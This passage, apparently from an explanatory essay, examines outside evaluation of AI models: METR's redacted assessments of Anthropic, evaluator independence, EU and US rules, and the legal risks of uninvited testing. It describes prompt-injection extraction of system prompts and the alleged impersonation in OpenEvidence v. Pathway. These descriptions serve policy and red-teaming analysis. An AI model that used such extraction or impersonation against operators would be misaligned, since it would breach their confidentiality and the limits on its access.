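The access also let METR check what Anthropic had told the public. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was accelerating the company's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. Querying Claude could not have revealed this difference between the two versions. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but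 found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

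On October 15 Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions. It can still require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). At the bank, a similar agreement might let an auditor publish the finding that the $50 limit exists only in the model's instructions, but not the code that proves it.

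### Who pays and who edits

Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work will include attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is also paying Accenture, although it says pooled or government funding would be better.

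The criteria for independence in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) include holding no equity in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially. Payment from that company is hard to reconcile with the second criterion. An evaluator with many other clients may depend less on the company than a small one with a single client, but it still has a reason to keep the contract.

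Evaluators who take no fee can face pressure too. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). In a pilot with several companies, METR offered a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without an announcement. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, its staff also challenged relatively few redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by the report but wants clearer standards for what assessors and the public should see.

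*Frontier AI Auditing*, from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, proposes a standard with four levels of assurance. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. If the level were stated, readers could see how much a favourable verdict depends on trusting the company, which they can't learn from the word "audited" alone.

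Agent developers often publish much less than Anthropic does. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents by academic researchers, found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some of the developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but a customer choosing an agent couldn't tell which ones had.

### What the rules require

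The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful models and asks signatories to have independent external evaluators test them, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. After release, signatories should give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version, its reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The AI Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

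California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could say so and still comply. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition of later amendments, largely follows California's approach but gives developers less time to report safety incidents.

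| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Outside evaluation | Does it reach a deployed agent's tools and permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, and voluntary | Expected, with exceptions | Partly: the model's developer should consider access to tools as a source of risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Disclosure of any use | No general duty to disclose or test them |
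| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Mainly disclosure | No general duty to disclose or test them |

None of the three gives the bank's auditor a right to see `issue_refund`. They place duties on the company that develops the model, and the bank only rents one. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't cover wrongly refunded fees. Since August 2026 the wider AI Act has generally required that customers know they are talking to an AI, but not which tools it has. Banking regulators can demand records under other laws, but an auditor without their powers can't.

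More rules may follow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that in November 2026 California officials proposed independent monitors inside AI laboratories, and Representative Lori Trahan released an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for a law that would make outside evaluation compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases the proposal on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that under the plan, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the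 government could block training or releases. Leading developers had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September that included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but a company with many small custom models can't.

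A law could avoid much of this by exempting smaller companies. SB 53's main duties, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An exemption also has a drawback, since safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. The plan would restrict Anthropic too, which counts somewhat against the charge, but a company can accept a burden if it expects the burden to hurt its rivals more.

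In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written in September about Amodei's earlier essay, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's criticism is a good reason for someone other than the developers to choose outside evaluators, pay them and decide what they may publish, but it doesn't show that using outside evaluators is a bad idea.

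Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval. A liability claim can also force a company to disclose its files, but only after something goes wrong. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, a court can order a company to disclose evidence if the injured person has a plausible case. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so a European customer couldn't use them to investigate a missing refund.

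### Testing without an invitation

Most people who probe an agent have no agreement with its operator. Suppose a tester has only her own account at a bank and wants to extract the system prompt of the bank's agent. In the United States, she would have to consider at least four kinds of law.

A bank's terms of service may forbid customers from probing its AI agent. OpenAI's terms, for example, prohibit attempts to reverse engineer its services or discover their underlying components. A company can sue over a breach, but closing the user's account is much simpler. Losing a bank account that receives one's salary is much worse than the inconvenience of losing a chatbot account.

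Computer-misuse law is less clear. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. A tester is allowed to use the chat, but the system prompt is arguably off limits. The court didn't decide whether such limits must be technical or can also come from a contract.

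Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy defines this research as finding or fixing security flaws in a way designed to avoid harm, so it might not cover a tester who only wants a list of an agent's tools. It also doesn't stop the company running the agent from suing.

The anti-circumvention provisions of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbid bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The bank would have to show that its prompt is a copyrighted work and that a line telling the model not to reveal the prompt is such a measure, and both claims are doubtful. An exemption for security research covers only devices the researcher has lawfully acquired or systems whose owner has agreed to the research. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to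 add an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI, partly because the obstacles researchers described came mostly from platforms' own rules.

Whether probing violates trade-secret law depends heavily on how the auditor learns the secret. Federal law treats misrepresentation as improper but expressly excludes reverse engineering from improper means. A court could also treat large-scale automated collection differently from a few questions. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy a vast number of insurance quotes could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. The owner must also have taken reasonable steps to keep the secret. A bank that protected its prompt with one sentence, against OWASP's advice not to rely on prompts for secrecy, might struggle to show that it had.

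### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

One lawsuit might have tested several of these questions. On February 26, 2025, OpenEvidence, whose AI answers doctors' medical questions, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and its co-founder Louis Mullie in federal court in Massachusetts. The complaint (OpenEvidence, 2025) alleges dozens of prompt injection attacks to make the system disclose proprietary information, which Pathway allegedly used to build a copycat product.

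Pathway also allegedly impersonated a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get past restrictions on non-medical users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). That allegation could have mattered as much as the prompts, because a court can find misrepresentation without deciding whether asking clever questions is theft. The complaint's third claim was for circumvention under the DMCA, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

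Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2025, calling it speculative and an attempt to thwart competition, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al*. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, then bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025 but kept the right to sue again, and planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case.

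OpenEvidence settled a similar suit against Veracity Health soon afterwards, and settled the Doximity case, which by then included claims on both sides, in October 2026, according to *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026). No trial will therefore establish whether Pathway did what OpenEvidence alleged, or whether extracting a system prompt through a chat window is illegal. The complaint still gives a cautious tester reason to use her own name and account.

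### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

A safe harbour is a promise, in law or from a company, not to punish people who follow certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI developers to promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers and not to suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts matters because a company can end a project by closing an account, without going to court.

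Legal uncertainty probably deters careful testers more than thieves, who already expect to break rules. Uninvited testers find things that invited ones may miss or be unable to publish. Willison needed no agreement with OpenAI to work out what ChatGPT's container could reach, and OpenAI had no chance to redact the results.

Operators have good reasons to hesitate to give auditors access. They can't easily tell an auditor from an attacker, and even an honest test can harm other customers or help a later attacker. A competitor could also copy a product under the pretext of research. Even trustworthy evaluators can be attacked. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and systematically probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

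The EU code addresses many of these worries. Signatories promise not to retaliate against the outside evaluators they give access to, provided that the evaluators don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. Evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

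That promise doesn't cover an uninvited customer, and it doesn't bind a bank that rents a model. The bank could adopt similar terms that limit testers to their own accounts and invented records, require them to stop if they reach someone else's data, and ask for a private report before publication. If OpenEvidence's allegations were true, Pathway would have broken such terms by using a false identity, regardless of what it asked the model. A customer who tested refunds between two of her own accounts would comply, and the bank could still keep its prompt and permission rules private.
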